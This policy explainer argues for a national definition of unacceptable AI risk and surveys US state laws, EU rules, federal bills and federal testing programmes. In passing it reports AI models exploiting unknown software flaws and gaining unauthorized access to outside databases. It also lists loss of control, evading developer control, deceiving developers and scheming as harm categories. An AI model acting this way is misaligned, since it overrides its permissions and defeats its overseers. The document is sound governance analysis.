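# A national definition of unacceptable AI risk as a basis for frontier AI testing standards

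## What is a "North Star" risk definition?

A national definition of unacceptable AI risk is a single public statement, backed by a government's authority, of which harms from artificial intelligence a country will not accept and how likely those harms may become before someone has to act. Governments and companies already test the most capable AI models, and every such test needs a threshold for failure. A national definition would give all testers the same basis for setting that threshold. A health agency testing whether a model can help with pathogens and a defence agency testing its hacking ability would then derive their pass marks from the same source. "North Star" is a label for this idea, after the fixed star that many ships can steer by. The phrase has no established author in this sense, and "national risk definition" works just as well.

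The United States has no national definition of unacceptable AI risk. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported in December that President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies had signed a voluntary accord in September, built largely around internal and external safety auditors, and that Democrats would have a chance to write binding rules when they retake Congress in 2027. Federal testing falls in large part to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), by November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had stopped publishing its research. It had no permanent leader and a budget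 of $10 million a year.

### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that developers build on them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples. Newer models have since overtaken all three, so the same definition now covers different models.

A hazard is anything with the potential to cause harm. A model that can teach a novice to grow a dangerous pathogen is a hazard even if no one ever asks it to.

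Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The same model with expert knowledge of pathogens poses a small risk on a locked government server and a much larger one on the open internet. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that standards define risk in two conflicting ways. ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as dangers. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, counts only the probability and severity of harm. A national risk definition needs the safety meaning, because under the general one an agency could offset a model's dangers with its benefits when assessing risk, and outsiders would not see the trade-off.

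An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. For example, testers might give a model a simulated company network to hack and record how far it gets. A testing standard is an agreed set of rules for running, reporting and judging an evaluation. For the hacking test, it might specify the network, the tools, the number of attempts and the score at which the model fails.

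A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability of a harm of a given severity. In a template from Koessler and colleagues, the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers required safeguards or a halt, such as the ability to give a non-expert working instructions for a biological weapon. People often confuse the two. Koessler and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 2023 safety policy used the name "risk thresholds" for limits it had set in terms of model capabilities. Capabilities are much easier to test than risk, but risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society has prepared.

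### From definition to decision

Six steps connect a statement of unacceptable harm to a verdict on a particular model. The table illustrates them with an invented example, and none of its figures come from a real policy.

| Link | Invented example | What kind of claim it is |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of unacceptable outcomes | A biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people | Value judgment |
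| Tolerated probability | No model may add more than 1 in 10,000 a year to the chance of such an attack | Value judgment |
| Risk model | An estimate of how many groups would try, where they fail today, and how far a model's help would carry them | Measurement, with a lot of estimation |
| Capability threshold | Bringing untrained people through the hardest laboratory step | Inference from the links above |
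| Test | Novices attempt a harmless stand-in for that step, some with the model and some without | Measurement |
| Decision | Release, release with safeguards, or hold back | Application of the rule, with judgment where the evidence is unclear |

No experiment can establish that 1,000 deaths is the right threshold, or that one chance in 10,000 is tolerable and one in 1,000 is not. Koessler and colleagues find that setting a tolerable probability involves three trade-offs: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty about both. They add that choosing to use a probability limit at all reflects an ethical viewpoint, which regulators and companies rarely make explicit. Such a limit tends to favour general welfare over individual rights. A government can design the limit to correct for this. The rules for US oil and gas facilities,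 for example, set stricter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

The risk model and the test are empirical work. A risk model traces the pathways from an AI model's abilities to a harm, and analysts use it to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the tolerated level unless safeguards reduced it. AI has so many uses that modeling every pathway is extremely hard, so Koessler and colleagues expect the first risk models to cover only a few key scenarios.

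AI companies have tended to set capability thresholds without first deciding what probability of harm is tolerable. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that developers considered whether a capability could possibly lead to large-scale harm, mostly without estimating how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict, since malicious actors may have no access to the model or defences may have improved, and presumably it can also make one too lax. Without a tolerable probability to compare against, nobody can really tell which.

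The empirical links are also less certain than the word "measurement" suggests. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research calls it "very difficult" to ensure that results are informative beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that results become more variable as evaluators move from single models to systems of many interacting agents. Estimates of the risk itself are worse still, and Koessler and colleagues rated them "highly unreliable". When a test is inconclusive, someone has to decide how much doubt to accept, which is another value judgment, made at the bottom of the chain with less scrutiny.

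For this reason, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve. That seems right, and it means a national risk definition could not be used as a formula for turning test scores into verdicts. Those who set capability thresholds could still use it to justify where they put them, and outsiders could check the thresholds against it.

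### Which models, which harms, how much risk

"Defining dangerous AI" can mean deciding which models a rule covers, which harms count, or how much risk of those harms is tolerable. In a school exam, these would be the list of candidates, the syllabus and the pass mark. A policy can define one of the three precisely and leave the others undefined.

The exact numbers in AI policy tend to set which models or developers the rules cover. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and an earlier US executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a legislative blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would cover only developers that passed the 10²⁶ threshold and had also spent at least $100 million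 on training in the past year. These figures are popular because a developer can know them before training begins. But Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* says a computing figure "is a screen, not a definition of risk", since developers can arrange their training to stay below it and better algorithms can produce the same capabilities with less computing.

Executive Order 14409, the basis of the current US testing framework, instead classes a model as a "covered frontier model" when it meets a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* notes that the order contains no public definition of the term. One objection is that the benchmark is secret. Another is that even a public benchmark for bringing models into the framework wouldn't settle which cyberattacks the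 country refuses to risk, or at what probability.

Lists of harms are also easy to find. ARI's blueprint covers five domains: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; offensive cyber capability; automated AI research; harmful manipulation; and autonomy, which includes loss of control. Senator Maria Cantwell's October 2026 proposal, summarised in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, loss of human control, and autonomous agents that escape secure testing environments. The lists largely overlap, though only ARI's includes manipulation and automated AI research.

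Neither list specifies a tolerated probability. Under ARI's blueprint, each developer would write its own thresholds for responding to a danger, in terms of model behaviour or test results, and a federal regulator would hold the developer's whole safety framework to minimum standards. This division of labour may be sensible, but it leaves the regulator to decide later how much risk is too much. A tester who has only the list knows which dangers to look for but not when to fail the model.

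A statement of tolerable risk needs both a likelihood and a severity. Either can be a number, a range or a word, although Koessler and colleagues observe that purely verbal limits seem very uncommon in regulation. Many industries set two limits rather than one. The activity stops if the risk exceeds the upper limit, and between the two the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Google made a looser commitment in 2018, promising to proceed with a materially risky application only where it believed the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". Koessler and colleagues are willing to count that as a risk threshold, "albeit a very vague one".

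A single phrase can do all three jobs. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential paper, defined frontier models as highly capable models that could have dangerous capabilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". The phrase is worded as a rule about which models are covered, but nobody can apply it without first deciding which harms are severe and how much danger is "sufficient". The paper acknowledged that it was unclear where the line should fall and that its wording lacked the precision that regulation needs.

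A national risk definition has to name the harms and state how much risk is tolerable. Other rules can specify which models to test. That list will change as training gets cheaper, but an attack that kills thousands of people is just as unacceptable when a small model made it possible.

### The problem it would solve

Testers currently use different criteria. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, counts twelve developers that have published their own safety policies. Felt and Pan (2026), in *Governance of AI*, describe a patchwork of policies and voluntary guidelines in which each federal agency relies on its existing powers. Some criteria are also not public. ARI claimed in August 2026 that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". Homeland Security Newswire's *The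 White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that outsiders cannot tell whether an approval reflects sound testing or political favour.

Critics with quite different politics object to companies setting risk thresholds themselves. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a paper hostile to much of the AI safety movement, argues that without public thresholds, industry laboratories and AI safety organisations have taken over life-and-death decisions that belong to democratic processes. Koessler and colleagues, who work in AI governance, likewise regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to set the thresholds.

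*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal from November, lists "No common measuring stick" as the first problem. It proposes a common hazard scale modelled on nuclear hazard categories and laboratory biosafety levels. NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale together within six months, and each level would have its own required safeguards. This comes close to a national risk definition, but the proposal does not set a tolerated probability of harm, so the agencies would still have to decide how much risk may remain at each level once the safeguards are in place.

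A shared tolerance would mainly add comparability to a shared scale. A developer can end up accepting more risk from a model's autonomy than from its powers of persuasion because nobody has put the two in the same units, and two agencies can end up accepting different levels of risk for the same reason. Koessler and colleagues concede that good risk estimates alone would fix this, without a threshold. Their better argument is that companies have strong incentives to decide that a risk is acceptable once they have seen the result, and a limit fixed in advance makes that harder. But the limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, so it only helps if somebody independent checks them.

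There are two common worries about any such definition. The first is that it may be too vague to constrain anyone. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), for example, criticises a proposed federal framework that uses "severe risk" to trigger duties on evaluation, whistleblowing and liability but never defines the term. The second is that it may be too rigid, and hold agencies to a list of harms or a number that no longer fits the technology.

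## What do laws and bills already call unacceptable?

Few laws explicitly call an AI risk unacceptable. Lawmakers have mostly defined how severe a harm must be to count, and required developers to assess, disclose and manage the risk of it. American laws and bills usually set the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. None of the enacted laws below limits how likely such a harm may be. One federal bill includes a test of how much risk is tolerable, but the test weighs the risk against a model's benefits and sets no maximum.

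Three US states and the European Union have definitions of this kind in law. *California SB 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also called SB 315, take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's definition is in the AI Act, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) offers developers a voluntary way to comply. At the federal level, the United States has only proposals: the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the Senate, and the American AI Security Act, a House bill that MeriTalk reported on in November.

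| Text | Harm covered | Numerical floor | Causal wording | Tolerated probability | Who decides what is tolerable | Testing that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 (law) | Disasters through help with weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or crimes, or loss of control | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | The model "will materially contribute" | None; the risk must be "foreseeable and material" | The developer, in its own published framework | The developer's own assessments; Illinois adds a yearly compliance audit from 2028 |
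| EU AI Act (law) and Code of Practice (voluntary) | Significant impact on the EU market, through a model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, rights or society | None | "Actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects that can spread at scale | None in the Act; Code signatories write their own criteria | The developer | Evaluations throughout the model's life |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | As in the state laws, plus help with cyber weapons | Same as the state laws | The model "will materially contribute" | No figure; benefits must outweigh the risk | Private verifiers under a Commerce Department licence | Assessments of the largest developers at least every six months |
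| AI Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Loss of control, weaponization, threats to infrastructure, scheming, erosion of civil liberties, competition and labour markets | None | An incident "relating to" an AI system that "involves" one of these | None | Congress, after seeing test results | Compulsory testing by the Energy Department |
| American AI Security Act (bill, as MeriTalk describes it) | Serious cyber threats; chemical, biological or radiological weapons | None reported | Capabilities that could enable or assist the harm | None reported | The National Security Agency (NSA), through its recommendations | NSA review before release, for 30 days and up to 30 more |

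### One template in three states

The central term in SB 53 is "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster above the floor. The disaster must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

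Deaths and serious injuries count together, so an attack that kills 5 people and seriously injures 46 exceeds the floor. The harm must come from a single incident, so the definition would not cover a model that helped a hundred poisoners kill one person each, even though the toll would be twice the floor. The definition also does not grade disasters above the floor. It puts a chemical release that seriously injures 51 people in the same category as a pandemic that kills a million, although any sensible risk threshold would set a far lower maximum probability for the pandemic.

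SB 53 does not define "materially contribute". The phrase presumably covers a model that is one of several causes, because another clause excludes harm from a model combined with other software only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

Another exclusion sets a baseline for marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what people could already do. A developer need not count information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source, such as a textbook, other than a foundation model (the law's term for a general-purpose AI model). Information available only from a rival's chatbot therefore still counts. Otherwise, every developer could cite last year's models as proof that its new one adds no risk.

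The only wording about probability in SB 53 is "foreseeable and material". It helps determine which risks a developer has to manage, but not when the developer has to stop. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a framework that describes how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards and decide on release. If such a developer finds a foreseeable and material risk of mass death in a new model, it can publish a summary of the finding, apply the safeguards in its framework and release the model without breaching the law.

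New York's amended RAISE Act copies California's definition almost word for word. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act. A developer that violates its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

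Illinois followed with a law signed on 6 July 2026, according to the government technology supplier Carahsoft. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state to adopt "the same core regulatory template". The law's main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the most significant departure from the other two laws. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, including following its own framework. The auditor does not have to judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable, so a developer with lax thresholds could still get a clean report.

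Three legislatures have now adopted the same minimum severity threshold, and the FRONTIER Act repeats it. The United States has come close to a national answer on how severe a harm must be to count as unacceptable, mostly because drafters copied one another.

### California's first year

SB 53 is a deliberately modest law. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, presents it as the successor to SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the law's rationale. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, but delay may leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence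 behind it, and public bodies check their claims.

That purpose probably explains why there is no tolerated probability. A law meant to gather information has to specify what developers report on, but lawmakers can decide how much risk is too much after they have seen the reports.

It is less clear how much California can verify. SB 53 does not give any state agency the job of testing models. Every three months, large developers must normally send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment of models they use internally, but they prepare these summaries themselves. All frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) complained that enforcement would depend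 on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General", which is a little harsh given these reporting requirements.

SB 53's incident reporting rules also have a gap. Loss of control over a model is reportable only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Singer and colleagues observe that since the law passed, models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Developers would usually not have to report a model that broke into another company's database and hurt nobody. They would have to report it if the damage exceeded $1 billion, or if the model had deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The Carnegie report says that California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents, and the narrow definition looks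 like one obstacle.

Other choices are still open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should triage incident reports. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly, anonymized account of the incidents it has reviewed. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of the models and developers that the law covers, but its mandate does not include the definition of catastrophic risk. In New York and Illinois, the responsible agencies can recommend changes to any part of their acts, so a gap in the list of harms is easier to raise there than in California, which wrote the list.

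### The European Union leaves acceptance to developers

The EU AI Act uses the term "systemic risk". Its definition, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, covers risks that are specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, for example through products that other firms build on a model.

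The EU definition is much broader than the American template. A model that led thousands of employers to discriminate against job applicants might pose a systemic risk in Europe, but it would not pose a catastrophic risk in California. The EU definition is also much less precise, because it sets no minimum number of victims or amount of financial damage.

The EU AI Act uses the safety meaning of risk, which combines the probability and severity of harm (European Commission, *Article 3*), but its definitions give no figure for either.

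The Code of Practice goes further than any of the American state laws on one point. In its fourth commitment, signatories promise to specify "systemic risk acceptance criteria", determine whether a model's risks meet them, and decide on that basis whether to proceed with developing, selling or using the model.

However, each developer writes its own criteria, so one signatory can accept the same chance of the same attack that another rejects, without either breaking its commitment. The Code's requirements for method are stricter. According to the European Commission's text, measures should be at least state of the art unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk, and model evaluations are integral to the whole life of a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects developers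 to test and secure their models. A developer can meet all these requirements and still have no outside standard for deciding when test results are unacceptable.

Signing is also optional. In a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute, the independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter call the Code a voluntary tool and the chapter "a way of complying" with the Act. The Act's systemic-risk duties apply to the most advanced models whether or not their developers have signed.

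### The federal bills

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the only text here with a general test of how much catastrophic risk is tolerable. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it in July 2026, with Democrat Lori Trahan as co-author. Its phrase "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" had already appeared in the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, which accompanied a discussion draft in June. Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable when it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both.

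The natural way to apply this is to multiply the probability of a disaster by its cost and compare the result with the model's expected benefits. If two hypothetical models each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $5 trillion, including some monetary value for the lives lost, the expected loss from each is $50 billion. A model with expected benefits of $100 billion passes and one with expected benefits of $40 billion fails, even though they are equally dangerous. Because a more popular product has larger expected benefits, it can have a higher probability of disaster and still pass.

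The bill's rule of weighing risks against benefits is a weak definition of unacceptable risk, because any risk becomes acceptable if the forecast benefits are large enough. Developers have a strong incentive to forecast large benefits, and the people who would die in an attack may never have used the model. The calculation also requires a price on human life, which the bill does not supply. The rule does have an advantage over a fixed ceiling, which could keep a model that speeds up medical research off the market because of a risk far smaller than the good it would do.

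The Commerce Department would license private firms, called "independent verification organizations", to apply the test to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each applicant for a licence would submit a plan with its own benchmarks and methods, and an Under Secretary for AI Security would have to find every element of it adequate. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for assessments, which would probably include any numerical tolerance that emerged from the bill.

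The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This definition is circular. A catastrophic risk is already a foreseeable and material risk of disaster, so the word "present", read literally, covers any model that carries such a risk today, however small the chance of disaster. A court would probably require more urgency than that, but the definition doesn't specify how much.

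The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill (S. 2938), takes nearly the opposite approach. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. It covers a very wide list of "adverse AI incidents" and sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars in damage. One item on the list, a "loss-of-control scenario", includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, so a chatbot that answers in English after a user has asked for French would technically qualify.

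The bill makes more sense as a plan for research. The Energy Department would run standardized and classified tests to collect data on the likelihood of adverse incidents for each advanced system, and within 360 days it would recommend a permanent form of federal oversight. Few of these texts call for measuring probability as this bill does, but it doesn't say what probability would be too high. The bill would ban deploying an advanced system without taking part in the programme, with a fine of at least $1 million a day, but a developer that took part and got terrible results could still deploy. The sponsors seem to want the measurements before anyone sets the limit, which is reasonable, but a likelihood of "adverse incidents" would be hard to interpret because the term covers both mass casualties and chatbots disobeying instructions.

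Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models, along with information on training, safety tests and deployment plans, before release or after substantial modification. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, but could release it without doing so if the government missed its deadline. By contrast, the testing framework under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. The NSA would in effect decide what is tolerable one model at a time, and MeriTalk's account mentions no threshold of severity or probability that the agency would have to apply.

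None of these bills was law in early December 2026. The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee, and Gottheimer's went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence. Unless both chambers pass them first, all three will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) puts the Democrats' majorities after the midterms at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

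The FRONTIER Act has the clearest prospects, though perhaps in a revised form. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, Trahan is reworking the bill and may advance it without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting, add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, and override only state laws that are less strict. None of the reported changes concern the definition of catastrophic risk or the weighing of benefits.

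Illinois law allows for a federal law of this kind. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the state must designate federal rules that are at least substantially equivalent on incident reporting, risk mitigation and audits, and complying with those rules would satisfy the matching state duties.

### One cyberattack under three texts

Suppose a criminal gang uses a frontier model to write malicious software. The gang picks the targets, directs each stage of the attack and shuts down a large chain of hospitals. Forty patients die, and the damage to equipment and data comes to $2 billion. The definitions cover harm that might happen, so the question is whether a developer would have had to consider such an attack beforehand.

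SB 53 probably would not cover this attack. The $2 billion in damage is enough to meet the act's threshold for harm, although the forty deaths alone are not (another 11 serious injuries would be needed). But the model's role in the attack does not qualify. Expert-level assistance counts only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a cyberattack counts only if the model conducts it with no meaningful human oversight. Here people were in charge throughout. The legislature mentions "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as a source of catastrophic risk in its findings at the start of the act, so the omission is hard to reconcile with the law's stated aims.

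The cyberattack would probably count if the gang had given the model one instruction and left it to run the attack alone. SB 53 does not specify how much supervision is "meaningful", so it is unclear whether an operator who glances at the screen every few hours provides enough. If the gang had stolen the model's weights, the numerical parameters it runs on, the developer would have to report the theft as a critical safety incident because people died as a result, even if fewer than 50 did.

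The FRONTIER Act would cover the original attack if the malicious software is a "cyber weapon", a term the bill leaves undefined, and if the model's help was "not publicly available". If a free model that anyone can download would have given the same help, the developer could argue that the help was publicly available. California's "expert-level" test for the other weapons doesn't allow this argument. Even if the Act covers the attack, the verifier would still compare the risk with the model's benefits, and might find that a small chance of 40 deaths and $2 billion in damage is acceptable for a widely used product. After the attack, the developer would have 72 hours to report it.

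Whether an attack counts under the Risk Evaluation Act depends on who was attacked and by whom. A threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure counts, and a large hospital chain very likely qualifies as critical infrastructure. The deaths and financial losses make no difference, and an attempt that hurt nobody would also count. If the same gang had used the same software to do $2 billion of damage to a chain of clothing shops, the attack might not count unless the gang was an adversary of the US government or had lost control of the model.

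## What do agencies and developers test against now?

No American law sets a maximum probability of disaster, so agencies and developers test frontier models against other criteria. Federal scientists measure what a model can do in a few dangerous fields, but they have apparently not published a score at which a model fails. The National Security Agency (NSA) has a classified threshold for hacking ability. Developers have their own thresholds, which each company words differently.

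### Federal testing at CAISI

CAISI, the testing centre inside NIST, depends on voluntary agreements with developers. Its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, reached the first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. In May 2026 the centre renegotiated both and added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concludes that every major US frontier developer now participates, although Meta was not among the five. It also notes that the centre has no permanent legal standing.

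The agreements allow testing before and after release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased. NIST does not seem to have announced a newer total. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so testers can find out what an attacker could get from a model after defeating them. Most people will use a different version, so these results don't directly measure the risk of the released product.

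Other agencies take part through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which CAISI chairs. In March, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) listed the other members as the Departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. By May, NIST counted participants from more than 10 agencies. When the taskforce launched, MeriTalk reported that it would cover nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Many of the agencies that would have to apply a national risk definition therefore already meet in one group. The goals in NIST's March slides are to coordinate testing, draw on each agency's expertise and distribute the findings, and they do not include agreeing on how much risk is unacceptable.

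A recent example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed in partnership with the centre. The questions cover knowledge that could be used for good or harm, such as how to carry out a synthesis. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported in October that Scale had tested roughly 30 frontier models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. Models often identified a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

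A score of 67% is neither a pass nor a fail. It would be alarming if the correct answers were the ones a novice needs to make a nerve agent, and much less so if any textbook contains them. Scale describes the benchmark as a way to study uplift, the increase in a person's success due to a model's help. Accuracy on a set of questions is only a proxy for uplift, which depends on what people manage to do with the answers.

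None of the centre's tests seems to have a public pass mark. For now, a bad result leads to a conversation between the government and the developer. NIST's announcement of the agreements mentions no failing score and no consequence for a model that does badly. It says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements" and give the government a clear understanding of what the models can do.

Test results have also become harder to find. Tech Policy Press wrote in August that, days after the June executive order, the administration had reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on its model assessments. The centre has continued to publish some research, so the Associated Press' later statement that it had stopped is a little too broad. NIST lists publications on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June and August, and a guide to handling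 incidents during training and evaluation, published under the centre's new name, CAISSI. Anyone can download the two Chinese models, so the centre could test them without an agreement. The gap seems to be in public reporting on American models, which the centre tests under agreements.

The centre's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, according to La Nación's version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, while others think that closeness to the president could bring more prominence and money. Leadership has been unstable too. One director lost the job within days in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Head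 of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. With no public pass mark, outsiders would find it very hard to notice if political pressure changed a verdict.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It created a second track of testing, limited to hacking ability and led by the NSA. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out four steps:

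1. The NSA and other agencies develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The NSA Director, after consulting other officials, determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
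4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners. These get early access so that they can, among other things, strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The process does not end with the government approving or rejecting the model. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The classified threshold therefore determines which models the government examines, and a model that far exceeds it goes through the same voluntary process as one that barely meets it.

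The length of the review was a compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. Neither figure seems to be based on an estimate of how long it takes to find a dangerous capability. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review may be too short to identify potential risks. It also warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or the criteria are too narrow.

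Agencies had 60 days to design the framework. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final, but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date on which companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). An official said that talks on next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

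It is debatable how voluntary the framework is. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form, but with "significant institutional architecture" behind it. TechTarget questions whether companies that sell to federal agencies, or want to, can really decline. The government has also shown that it can put pressure on developers in other ways. Tech Policy Press describes a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models this summer under an export control order, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that lawmakers consider how such actions affect companies' compliance. A developer that watched this happen to a competitor may well prefer granting 30 days of access to risking a similar shutdown.

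### The dispute over secrecy

Critics' first complaint is that a developer cannot tell in advance whether its model will count as a covered frontier model, because the term has no public definition. Michelle De Mooy, a governance consultant, argues in Tech Policy Press that a developer should be able to predict this before a training run ends. She also points out that nobody has published when the 30 days begin, what would justify an extension or how the government chooses trusted partners. About 100 organisations already have early access.

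The second complaint, from the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside experts to catch errors. The order's wording is slightly less clear. It gives the Director the "determination" of the threshold, and says only that developers can engage "the Federal Government" on whether a particular model meets it. But since the benchmark is classified and the NSA helps to run it, the criticism probably holds in practice.

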